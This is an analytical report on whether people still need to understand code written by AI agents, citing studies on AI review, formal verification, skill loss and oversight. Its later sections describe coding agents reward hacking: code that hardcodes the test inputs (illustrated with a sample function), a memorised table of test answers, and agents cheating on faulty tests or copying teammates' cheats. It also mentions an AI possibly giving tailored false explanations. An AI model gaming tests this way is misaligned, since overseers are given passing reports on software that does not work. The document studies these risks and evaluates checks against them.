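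Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide alone what goes into a program. But all of these defects had reached the published code, so anyone who reviewed the changes had missed them. Finding a third of them is a real improvement. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the comparison, is also no longer close to the best available.

In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested whether AI reviewers could find issues that people had raised. Eight leading models found between 15% and 31% of them, and they did worse when given more of the surrounding code.

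AI reviewers can also be too strict. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking the models to give their reasoning before their verdict helped more than any other change. A reviewer that often rejects correct work is a poor substitute for reading the code, because someone then has to read it to check whether the objection is valid.

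An AI reviewer that is allowed to rewrite code can break code that worked. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models review and revise each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude Opus 4.7's revisions raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed hidden tests from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's revisions lowered the share for Claude's solutions from 91.4% to 82.8%, because they fixed 3 solutions and broke 13.

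*The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends accepting a change only if several independent agents approve it, though it concedes that a model may miss the kinds of flaws it tends to write.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, three reviewers will all miss a given fault 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are faults that fool every reviewer. Those make up 10% of all serious faults, and adding reviewers will not catch them. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining faults, but all three miss only about 0.1% of them.

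| Number of reviewers | Faults that all miss, if misses are independent | Faults that all miss, if half of each one's misses are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

In the last column, a second reviewer is well worth paying for, but a third adds almost nothing. If 1,000 serious faults arrive in a year, three reviewers miss about 101 of them. A company that assumed the reviewers missed faults independently of one another would expect them to miss only 8.

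Using different models should reduce the overlap, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The study also has only one author, who had to discard some records because he couldn't confirm their origin.

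Even models from different companies can make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

That last figure suggests that a company should investigate any objection instead of counting votes, though this will raise more false alarms. If three reviewers each independently reject 6% of good changes, about 17% of good changes will draw at least one objection.

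It is unclear whether the overlap in models' errors will shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models mostly on multiple-choice questions, found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors. But in Nogueira and colleagues' programming problems, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. A company would need to know the share of serious software faults that every current reviewer misses, which neither study measured.

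A single test can also be more reliable than agreement among many AI agents. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them told to look for reasons to disagree, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test of the software showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### Proof, and what the specification leaves out

Formal verification can rule out faults that no test or reviewer would find. It has four parts:

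1. Somebody writes a specification in a formal language.
2. Somebody writes the program.
3. Somebody writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.
4. A small program called a kernel checks each step of the proof.

If the kernel accepts the proof, nobody needs to read the program or the proof. AI agents can do the first three steps. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced a proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Hardly anyone will read that much, but a mathematician can read the statement of the theorem. The equivalent for software is the specification, which a person has to understand well enough to notice what is missing.

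Suppose the water company wants to sort its bills by amount. The specification requires that, whatever list goes in, no item in the output is larger than the one after it. An agent writes this:

```
def sort_bills(amounts):
    return []
```

An empty list has no items in the wrong order, so the function meets the specification and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of that, even though the company has lost all its bills. Requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't help much, because the function could return a list of zeros. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A good way to find such gaps is to ask what the simplest program that meets the specification would do.

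Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, used about 660 sessions of Claude Code to build lean-zip, a library for compressing files. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gibibyte returns exactly the original. No set of tests could establish that for every input. But a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem without saving any space. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the library makes files smaller, but ordinary tests can. Lean (2026) reports that an AI-converted version of the compression library zlib was proved correct and also passed its test suite.

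A researcher ran the verified library on 105 million fuzzing inputs and found no memory errors in its own code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that the fuzzing did find two faults, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The other was a way to make the library unusable through a part that Morrison's project hadn't verified.

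The checker can have bugs too. In September 2026 Trail of Bits showed that all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had a bug that let them accept a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Checking a proof with several independent kernels offers some protection, because a bogus proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. The Lean project lists several, written in different programming languages.

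AI systems are getting better at the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 27% of those in Lean. On a simpler task, where the model only has to get Dafny to verify a program, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

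Those models received a specification. Systems that also had to write one did worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that on another benchmark OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, correct specifications for 52.3% and complete proofs for 4.9%. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of seven freely available models couldn't produce a single verified Dafny program from a plain-language description. Newer models would probably do much better on these tasks. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) warns in its title of a different problem, that verification may prove very little about the code. Dafny, for instance, accepts without proof any claim that a programmer marks as an axiom.

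Even a perfect prover wouldn't help with the late fees if the specification itself counted weekends.

### Watching the program in use

A company can also release a change, track measurements such as the number of refunds, and roll back to the previous version if any of them leaves its normal range. To limit the damage, it can give the new version to a few customers first.

Small trials can miss rare faults. Suppose the water company has 50,000 customers and tries a new billing program on 500 of them. A fault that affects one customer in a thousand has a 39% chance of affecting anyone in the trial. If it does, somebody or something still has to recognise that the bill is wrong.

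People therefore have to understand which measurements would reveal a failure that matters, and which failures a rollback wouldn't undo.

### A healthcare platform whose operator had no engineering training

Ferris and Bonilla describe the operator of a software platform who had to rely on almost all of these substitutes. She had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built the platform herself, so reviewing all of its code wasn't realistic. The platform handles note-taking, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice, and it also manages access, backups and audits. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

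She had developed this routine by trial and error:

1. At the start of each session, the main coding agent reads a rulebook, the current lists of tasks and problems, and reusable instructions from earlier work.
2. She describes the feature she wants, and approves or revises the agent's plan.
3. The agent writes the change, which must pass the project's tests.
4. A separate agent that hasn't seen the development conversation reviews it.
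5. She tries it out in a private copy of the platform.
6. She decides whether to put it into production.

The agents had no access to production data. For difficult decisions, she could put the same question to a council of models from several companies, and each model answered without seeing the others' responses. She could also send new agents to inspect large parts of the system for problems that the routine had missed.

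When she confirmed a fault, the agent repaired it, looked for similar ones and, where appropriate, added a test. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. To check a test, she had the original failure recreated and confirmed that the test then failed, which is mutation testing with one well-chosen fault.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting collection of checks with three public lists of security risks and the relevant parts of US health-privacy rules, none of which had guided her work. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for someone without training, although the models may well have learned the public lists. Coverage here means only that a check existed for an item, and several of the platform's checks turned out not to work.

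Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate from only the checks that had returned a result. If 20 out of 100 checks crash and 79 of the other 80 pass, the pass rate calculated this way is 99%, although only 79% of all the checks passed.

The most damaging failure came from a monitor that could act by itself. It mistook legitimate long-running work for a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

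Trying things out in the private copy was an effective way for her to see whether a page or a schedule worked. The clearest failures were in things she couldn't see, where she relied on reports from other software. She needed to know what each check had tested and what its result could prove, but not how each line of code worked. A backup is for restoring lost data, so a better monitor would restore one and compare it with the original. Working that out takes purpose understanding, and an engineer could have read every line of the monitor and still missed it.

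This account covers one operator and one platform, and she helped create the process she was describing. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the platform is secure, that it complies with the law, or that her routine led to fewer defects than another would have. The agents that reviewed each change came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it, so they may have missed some of the same faults, and she couldn't read the code to check.

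## What happens to people's understanding when AI writes the code

Companies that leave code unread usually plan for a person to step in if the AI can't fix a fault. That person would need to be good at diagnosing faults and to know the program well. Programmers used to acquire both the skill and the knowledge by writing the code themselves.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job partly because they think human operators are unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and must also take over when the automation fails.

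Bainbridge expected operators to do badly when they had to take over from a machine, because people lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a machine do the job, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over only when something is wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

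Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Operators learn how an industrial plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

An operator also has to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who responds to an alarm has to act without having had that time.

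Telling the operator to watch more closely doesn't help much. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving an agent's changes all day is probably similar.

Software is more forgiving than a chemical plant in some ways, since an engineer can often restore yesterday's version and the code doesn't change while she reads it. But she still has to work out what is wrong. Suppose an agent repairs 99 of the 100 faults that appear in the water company's billing program in a year. The remaining fault goes to an engineer who has practised on none of the others, and it is probably the hardest, since the agent couldn't fix it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of Bainbridge's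 argument three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Learning to program with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant that saw their code and would write the correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

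The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.74, which means that if the scores followed a bell curve, the average developer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill someone would need most when taking over from a failed agent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

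The developers without AI made more errors, and Anthropic suspects that they learned debugging by fixing them. But using AI didn't always go with a low score:

| How the developers used AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the result | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
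| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it do the debugging and checking | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these habits at random, though, so the scores don't show that asking good questions would let any developer use AI without losing understanding. Curious or able developers may both ask better questions and score higher. The top row also includes only two people, far too few to establish that its method works.

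The trial measured what people remembered minutes later, not what they could do after a year on the job. A broader review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), says that in experiments people repeatedly perform better while using AI, but their ability to work without it afterwards is unchanged or reduced. It adds that the results depend heavily on how people interact with the tool. The review doesn't claim that AI is already eroding skills on a large scale, and it warns that the available data captures the use of existing skills much more readily than the learning of new ones.

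In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, most participants said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One expected to "never be as good at programming as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". But in 12 of the 13 accounts, the juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax and library choice and instead asked about architecture, business rules and project conventions. Those conversations pass on an understanding of the software's design and purpose, which an engineer is less likely to get from a manual.

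### Understanding a program that an agent wrote

A developer can know a programming language well without understanding her own program. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues studied this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) by giving 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

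The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code, without seeing it except for short extracts:

| Task | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that occur in their code | 70% | 79% |
| Recognise their own code beside an equivalent version | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of their code is for | 63% | 86% |
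| Predict what would happen if a piece of it changed | 74% | 75% |

Overall, the students with the agent did much worse, with an effect size above 0.8. On the recognition questions, they scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. But they predicted the effects of a change as well as the students without the agent did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. If the second explanation is right, the students lost understanding of the individual lines of code but kept some understanding of the website's behaviour.

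The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own websites, and this time everyone used the chatbot. Those who had used the agent scored about four percentage points higher, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. In the statistical analysis, starting from a better website seems to have raised their scores by about 18 points, while understanding it less well seems to have lowered them by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the comprehension scores because understanding was not randomly assigned.

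Students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their code better, whichever tool they used. But when they used the agent, their websites were no better than the beginners'. A manager therefore couldn't have told from the finished websites which students could repair them later.

Students who reviewed the agent's work more carefully tended to understand it better. Those who accepted its changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another request. But even the careful reviewers scored lower on average than the chatbot group, which averaged about 84%.

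Most of the students preferred the agent, although they realised they understood less. Their ratings of their own understanding matched their test scores fairly well, so a company might learn something by asking its engineers what they understand, at least if honest answers aren't punished.

The participants were students building a toy website with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and nobody had told them to expect questions about their code. Professionals who know they will have to maintain a program may take more care.

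### How experienced developers stay in control

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Eleven of the 13 controlled the design, usually by writing the plan themselves or revising one the agent had drafted. The nine who used agents to write code in fields they knew well reviewed every change. In the survey, developers said they modified the agents' code about half the time on average, and 50 of the 99 mentioned deciding the architecture or requirements themselves.

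This is the best evidence that people can use agents heavily and still understand both the individual lines of code and the overall design. However, the developers read the code least when the work was unfamiliar and they had the most to learn. Three of the 13 were doing unfamiliar work, and they didn't necessarily review the code. Instead, they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output, and stepped in when something looked wrong.

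AI encourages people to take on unfamiliar work. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers reported in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), about 37% described doing things that had previously been beyond their reach. They also said that they learned new skills with AI and had to put their unspoken knowledge into words for it to follow. An engineer who explains to an agent why a billing program's reminder letters repeat the five-day grace period may well come to understand the program better. But Choudhuri also concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to judge that work themselves.

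Huang and colleagues surveyed people who were active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of those invited responded. They finished collecting data just before the November 2025 models came out, after which several prominent programmers stopped reading much of their code. Their results show what careful professionals did when agents needed constant correction, and many of those professionals may check code less carefully now.

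### More code and fewer comments

Bodkin and colleagues analysed a more recent and much larger sample of 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. The number of changed lines the median regular contributor submitted each quarter rose 183%, from about 6,300 to about 17,700.

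People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, although that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but less than 30% by 2026.

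Reviewers wrote less in general. In early 2024, they left about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, that had fallen to about 1.8 for pull requests without detectable AI use and 1.4 for those with it.

Reviewers may have spread the same attention over far more code rather than become careless. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers write as many comments as before, comments per line fall to about 35% of their old level, which is close to what happened.

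Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say, or leave several comments about spelling and miss a bug. Automatic checks may now catch small problems that reviewers used to point out. Agents may also write longer code for the same job, which would lower the comment rate even if people understood every change. Bodkin and colleagues left out the summaries that reviewers write at the end, and counted tool-generated files, which nobody would comment on. They treat such figures as a reason to investigate, not as proof that anyone has stopped understanding the code.

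The decline is still a bad sign, because review comments help spread understanding of a program's design within a team. If each part of a program now gets fewer than half as many comments, people probably learn less about it from each other. But these figures come from public projects, and nobody has published comparable ones for the code inside the leading AI companies.

### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the growing gap between how much code a team has and how much of it anyone understands. Suppose the water company's engineers can understand 5,000 new lines a month, and used to write about that many. If agents let the team produce 14,000 lines a month, the gap grows by 9,000 a month, or 108,000 lines in a year. If the engineers doubled the time they spend on review, the gap would still grow by 48,000 lines a year. The gap also widens whenever an engineer leaves or forgets what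 she knew.

Comprehension debt is different from technical debt, the extra work that poor code causes later. Code can be clean and well tested even if nobody on the team knows why it is there. Comprehension debt is also harder to notice, because it causes problems only when somebody has to change or repair the code, which may never happen.

Counting lines exaggerates the problem if new code follows a design that the team already knows. Ten new reports that work like the old ones give the team very little to learn. The debt is much more serious if the team no longer knows how the parts fit together.

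Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, and two of them described code that people didn't understand. One called it "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". The other, an engineering manager, could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they were where they were. In one of his projects, AI-generated changes had built up for several months without enough review. When the architectural problems became visible, the team had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature. He thought that without AI the team would have produced less code and might have noticed the problems sooner.

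### Rebuilding understanding on demand

One could reply that nobody needs to understand all this code in advance. When something breaks, an engineer can read the logs, find the change that caused the problem, and ask an AI model to explain the relevant code. Most code never needs such attention, so learning it all beforehand would be wasteful.

Some kinds of understanding are easier to restore than others. Logs show how the program behaved, if someone set them up to record the right things. A model can explain what each line does, and the engineer can check the explanation by running the code. The reasons for the design are harder to recover, because they survive only if the agent's plans and conversations were saved. An understanding of the program's purpose has to come from the contract or from people who know what the company promised.

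There is evidence that AI-written code is no harder for a newcomer to pick up. Stolze and Strässle cite an experiment with 151 professional developers, in which developers had to extend code that others had written. It made no significant difference whether the original developers had used AI. But the experiment compared newcomers with each other, and the water company needs to know how much slower a newcomer would be than an engineer who already understood the program.

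Catching up can take a while even with small programs. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, the main file for the students who had used the agent was only about 125 lines long. Students had their code in front of them for 20 minutes, but those who had understood it poorly at the start still seem to have done worse. They might have done better with an AI guide that could see their code, which the chatbot couldn't. A chief technology officer whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed said that reviewing a feature usually takes three to four times as long as generating it. By that estimate, an engineer would need six to eight hours to review what an agent wrote in two hours, and presumably longer if other changes had since been built on it.

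An AI's explanation of a program is also least trustworthy in some of the cases where an engineer has to take over. Suppose the billing agent can't stop the program charging fees on fees because it relies on the false assumption that late fees are never added to the amount owed. Its explanation of the program will contain the same mistake. If the agent has found the fault but lacks permission to change the live system, its explanation may be good. The engineer may not know which is the case. A model from another company might help, though different models often make the same errors.

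Another of the five practitioners, who is also a co-author of the paper, proposed a standard he called operational explainability. People don't have to understand every line, but they must be able to diagnose problems in the system and reconstruct how it works when they need to. He would support this with logs, diagrams and layers that let people see the structure without reading all the code. The chief technology officer thought the requirement should depend on the stakes. Perhaps nobody needs to understand any line of a short-lived prototype, but somebody should understand every statement in a database migration, which moves or restructures stored data.

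This is a sensible standard, but nobody in the study measured whether a team could meet it. A company could test its own team by planting a fault in a copy of the billing program, taking the agent away, and timing how long an engineer took to find the fault.

Whether that time is acceptable depends on how long the company can go without the program. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. She thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The water company could stop sending bills for two weeks while an engineer learned the program, but a hospital can't stop giving patients drugs for that long. Somebody at the hospital therefore needs to understand the ordering system before it fails, or the staff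 need another way to order.

The reply also assumes the company will still have engineers who can read and debug unfamiliar code, even with a guide. Those who learned to program before AI probably can. The debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggest that people who hand their work over to AI while learning may be less able to.

Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain the skills they need in an emergency by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. A software company could likewise have its engineers fix some faults without the AI agent. Such practice can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses.

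Agents currently fail often enough to give engineers some of this practice in their ordinary work. Bainbridge expected the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, to require the greatest investment in training. For the water company, that would mean paying engineers to do slowly what the agent does well, to prepare for a failure that might not happen for years.

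## Why a more capable AI can make understanding matter more

Keeping engineers in practice, as Bainbridge advised, prepares a company for an AI that tries to fix the billing program and fails. But the AI might also do something other than what the company asked, such as making the tests pass in whatever way is easiest. Competence is the ability to do what people ask, and trustworthiness is the tendency to actually do it, even when nobody would notice the difference. A bookkeeper who adds perfectly and embezzles is competent but not trustworthy, and her skill makes her harder to catch.

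The argument about superintelligence is mostly about competence. As agents get better at programming, they make fewer mistakes, so people have less reason to look for them. But people also give better agents more important work, and the faults in that work can be harder to see. Even if an AI coded far better than any human, that wouldn't settle whether people still need to understand its code, because they would also have to know whether it was aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals they intended.

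### Code that passes the tests and does nothing else

Reward hacking is earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how somebody grades the work. Suppose the water company asks an agent for the late-fee function and supplies only the two tests from the mutation-testing example, with a fee on $1,000 of nothing after three days and $20 after ten. The agent writes this:

```
def late_fee(amount_owed, days_late):
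    if amount_owed == 1000 and days_late == 10:
        return 20
    return 0
```

Both tests pass, yet almost no real customer will pay a late fee. Anyone who read the function would see the problem at once, but the test report doesn't show it. The mistake is fairly harmless here, because the company would soon notice that its income from late fees had vanished. The company might not notice the same trick in a part of the program that runs once a year.

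An agent can do this without anything like a motive. Developers train coding models partly by rewarding code that passes tests, which can also reward shortcuts that the tests miss.

Estimates of how often agents engage in reward hacking vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0%, for two Claude models from late 2025, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The figure ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% depending on the kind of task, and a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the overall rate by only about six percentage points. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no reward hacking on a set of competition maths problems, and concludes that whether agents hack depends on the task, while how they do it depends on the model.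 A company therefore can't assume that a rate from somebody else's benchmark applies to its own billing program.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that this isn't just incompetence. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and told them not to cheat. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was wrong.

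Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. The agents all ran the same model, so their ability was the same, but their trustworthiness depended on what they had just read.

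Catching the cheats didn't fully solve the problem either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the team's record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These rates don't describe ordinary work, because every problem contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But faulty tests are common in real projects, and so are teams of agents that read each other's code.

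### Whether better models cheat less

If more capable models also cheated less, people might not have to worry about competence and trustworthiness separately. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that they do. Agents worked on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. They could see tests of each feature by itself, but not a further set of tests that used several features together, as the instructions had said real users would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query.

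Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests. They did worse on the hidden tests, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the program. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. On tasks above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed all of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

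More capable models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too harsh. The memorised table is clearly a cheat, but an agent that made an honest attempt and couldn't make joining and grouping work together would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps mostly because they are more competent.

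Vaid's results, which separate the two better, show no simple trend. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated more often than the older GPT-4.1, whether or not it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Opus 5.5, which is as recent as Luna, didn't cheat at all.

People could end up worse off even if AI agents cheat less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats on 100 tasks out of 1,000 and the company's checks catch 95 of them, so 5 get through. A better agent cheats on only 40, but more subtly, and the checks catch 30, so 10 get through. Cheating has fallen by more than half, but twice as many cheats reach customers. The outcome depends on whether the checks improve as fast as the agents do.

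So greater capability can make understanding more important, but whether it does depends on how trustworthy the more capable systems turn out to be and how well people can tell.

### Trusting an AI without reading its code

Perhaps people could establish that an AI is aligned without reading the code it writes. A company doesn't reread everything a trusted engineer writes, because it can rely on her record, what her colleagues say, and how she behaved when she had a chance to cut corners. Developers can similarly give a model thousands of opportunities to cheat and see what it does. If that evidence became good enough, people could know that a superintelligent coder was trustworthy as well as competent, and they could stop reading its code to check for either.

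This is right in principle, and it means that the need to understand code depends partly on progress in testing and alignment, not only on how capable AI becomes. But the evidence is hard to get. Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only when it worked alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and had no reason to expect the 94%. Opus 5.5's record of 84 honest reports out of 84 is impressive, but a model that cheated 3% of the time would match it in about one in 13 runs of 84 reports. Vaid also cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier version, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models seems to depend on the setting.

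Some checks work even if nobody trusts the agent that wrote the code. If the specification is right, a machine-checked proof is as reliable from a dishonest agent as from an honest one. A hidden test can expose a special case that the agent added just to pass a visible test. For both checks, a person needs to know what the software is for, but not what each line does.

Understanding the code also has limits as a defence. In Yee's voting-machine experiment, skilled reviewers never found the hardest of the planted bugs, and an AI far better at programming than Yee could presumably hide a fault much better. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that some algorithms might take more intelligence to understand than any human has. An advanced AI could also tailor false explanations to whoever was listening. If that is right, people would have the least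 chance of understanding the work of an untrustworthy superintelligence, even though they would have the most reason to try. Reading code would help more with earlier systems, which can cheat well enough to pass the tests but still write code that people can follow.

The programmer Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that reading source code had never been enough to justify trust. His lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a trick in three steps:

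1. He changes a compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password of his own.
2. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would notice this. So he also makes the compiler recognise when it is translating a new version of itself, and has it add both changes to the result.
3. He compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source code.

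From then on, the source code of both programs contains nothing malicious, and a reviewer could understand every line of it. But the compiler people run still adds the secret password and copies the trick into every later version of itself. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you didn't totally create yourself.

Hardly anybody writes all of their own code, so programmers have always trusted other people. This weakens the case for insisting that somebody read everything an agent writes. It also shows that programmers who stopped reading machine code were trusting the people who made compilers, as well as the compilers' reliability. They had little reason to think those people were trying to deceive anyone.

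In 2009, David A. Wheeler described in detail a way to detect Thompson's trick without reading machine code. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. Under the right conditions, the final output should match the suspect compiler exactly, and a mismatch suggests that something is hidden. The method works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. A company that uses one AI model to check another needs the same kind of independence, which is hard to get when models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

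### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. According to Bodkin and colleagues, a 2016 paper defined it as using limited human supervision effectively when training AI, and a 2022 paper defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The focus of the definition moved from how little time people have to how much they can follow.

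Suppose an agent writes 14,000 lines of code a month for the water company. An engineer could understand any one line in a few minutes, but she doesn't have time to understand them all. Now suppose the agent writes a 200-line program that predicts burst pipes, using mathematics that nobody at the company can follow. Even with plenty of time, she can't tell whether the program is right.

If the engineer carefully checks a random tenth of the 14,000 lines, she learns roughly what the rest are like. Sampling doesn't help with the pipe program, because a random 20 lines of it are as baffling as the other 180. She would need something that makes the program easier to judge, such as a second AI that points out possible errors for her to check. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that has documented using such methods in production.

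They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. Testimony from AI companies fits this, because employees mostly describe code they don't read, not code they have tried and failed to understand. So a large amount of unread code is poor evidence that AI has outgrown human understanding, since people may just not have had time to read it.

### Approving and understanding

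A company can respond to the volume of AI output by having a person approve everything. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can independently see what the system is doing. Coding agents often ask users to approve a command without giving them a realistic way to assess what it will do.

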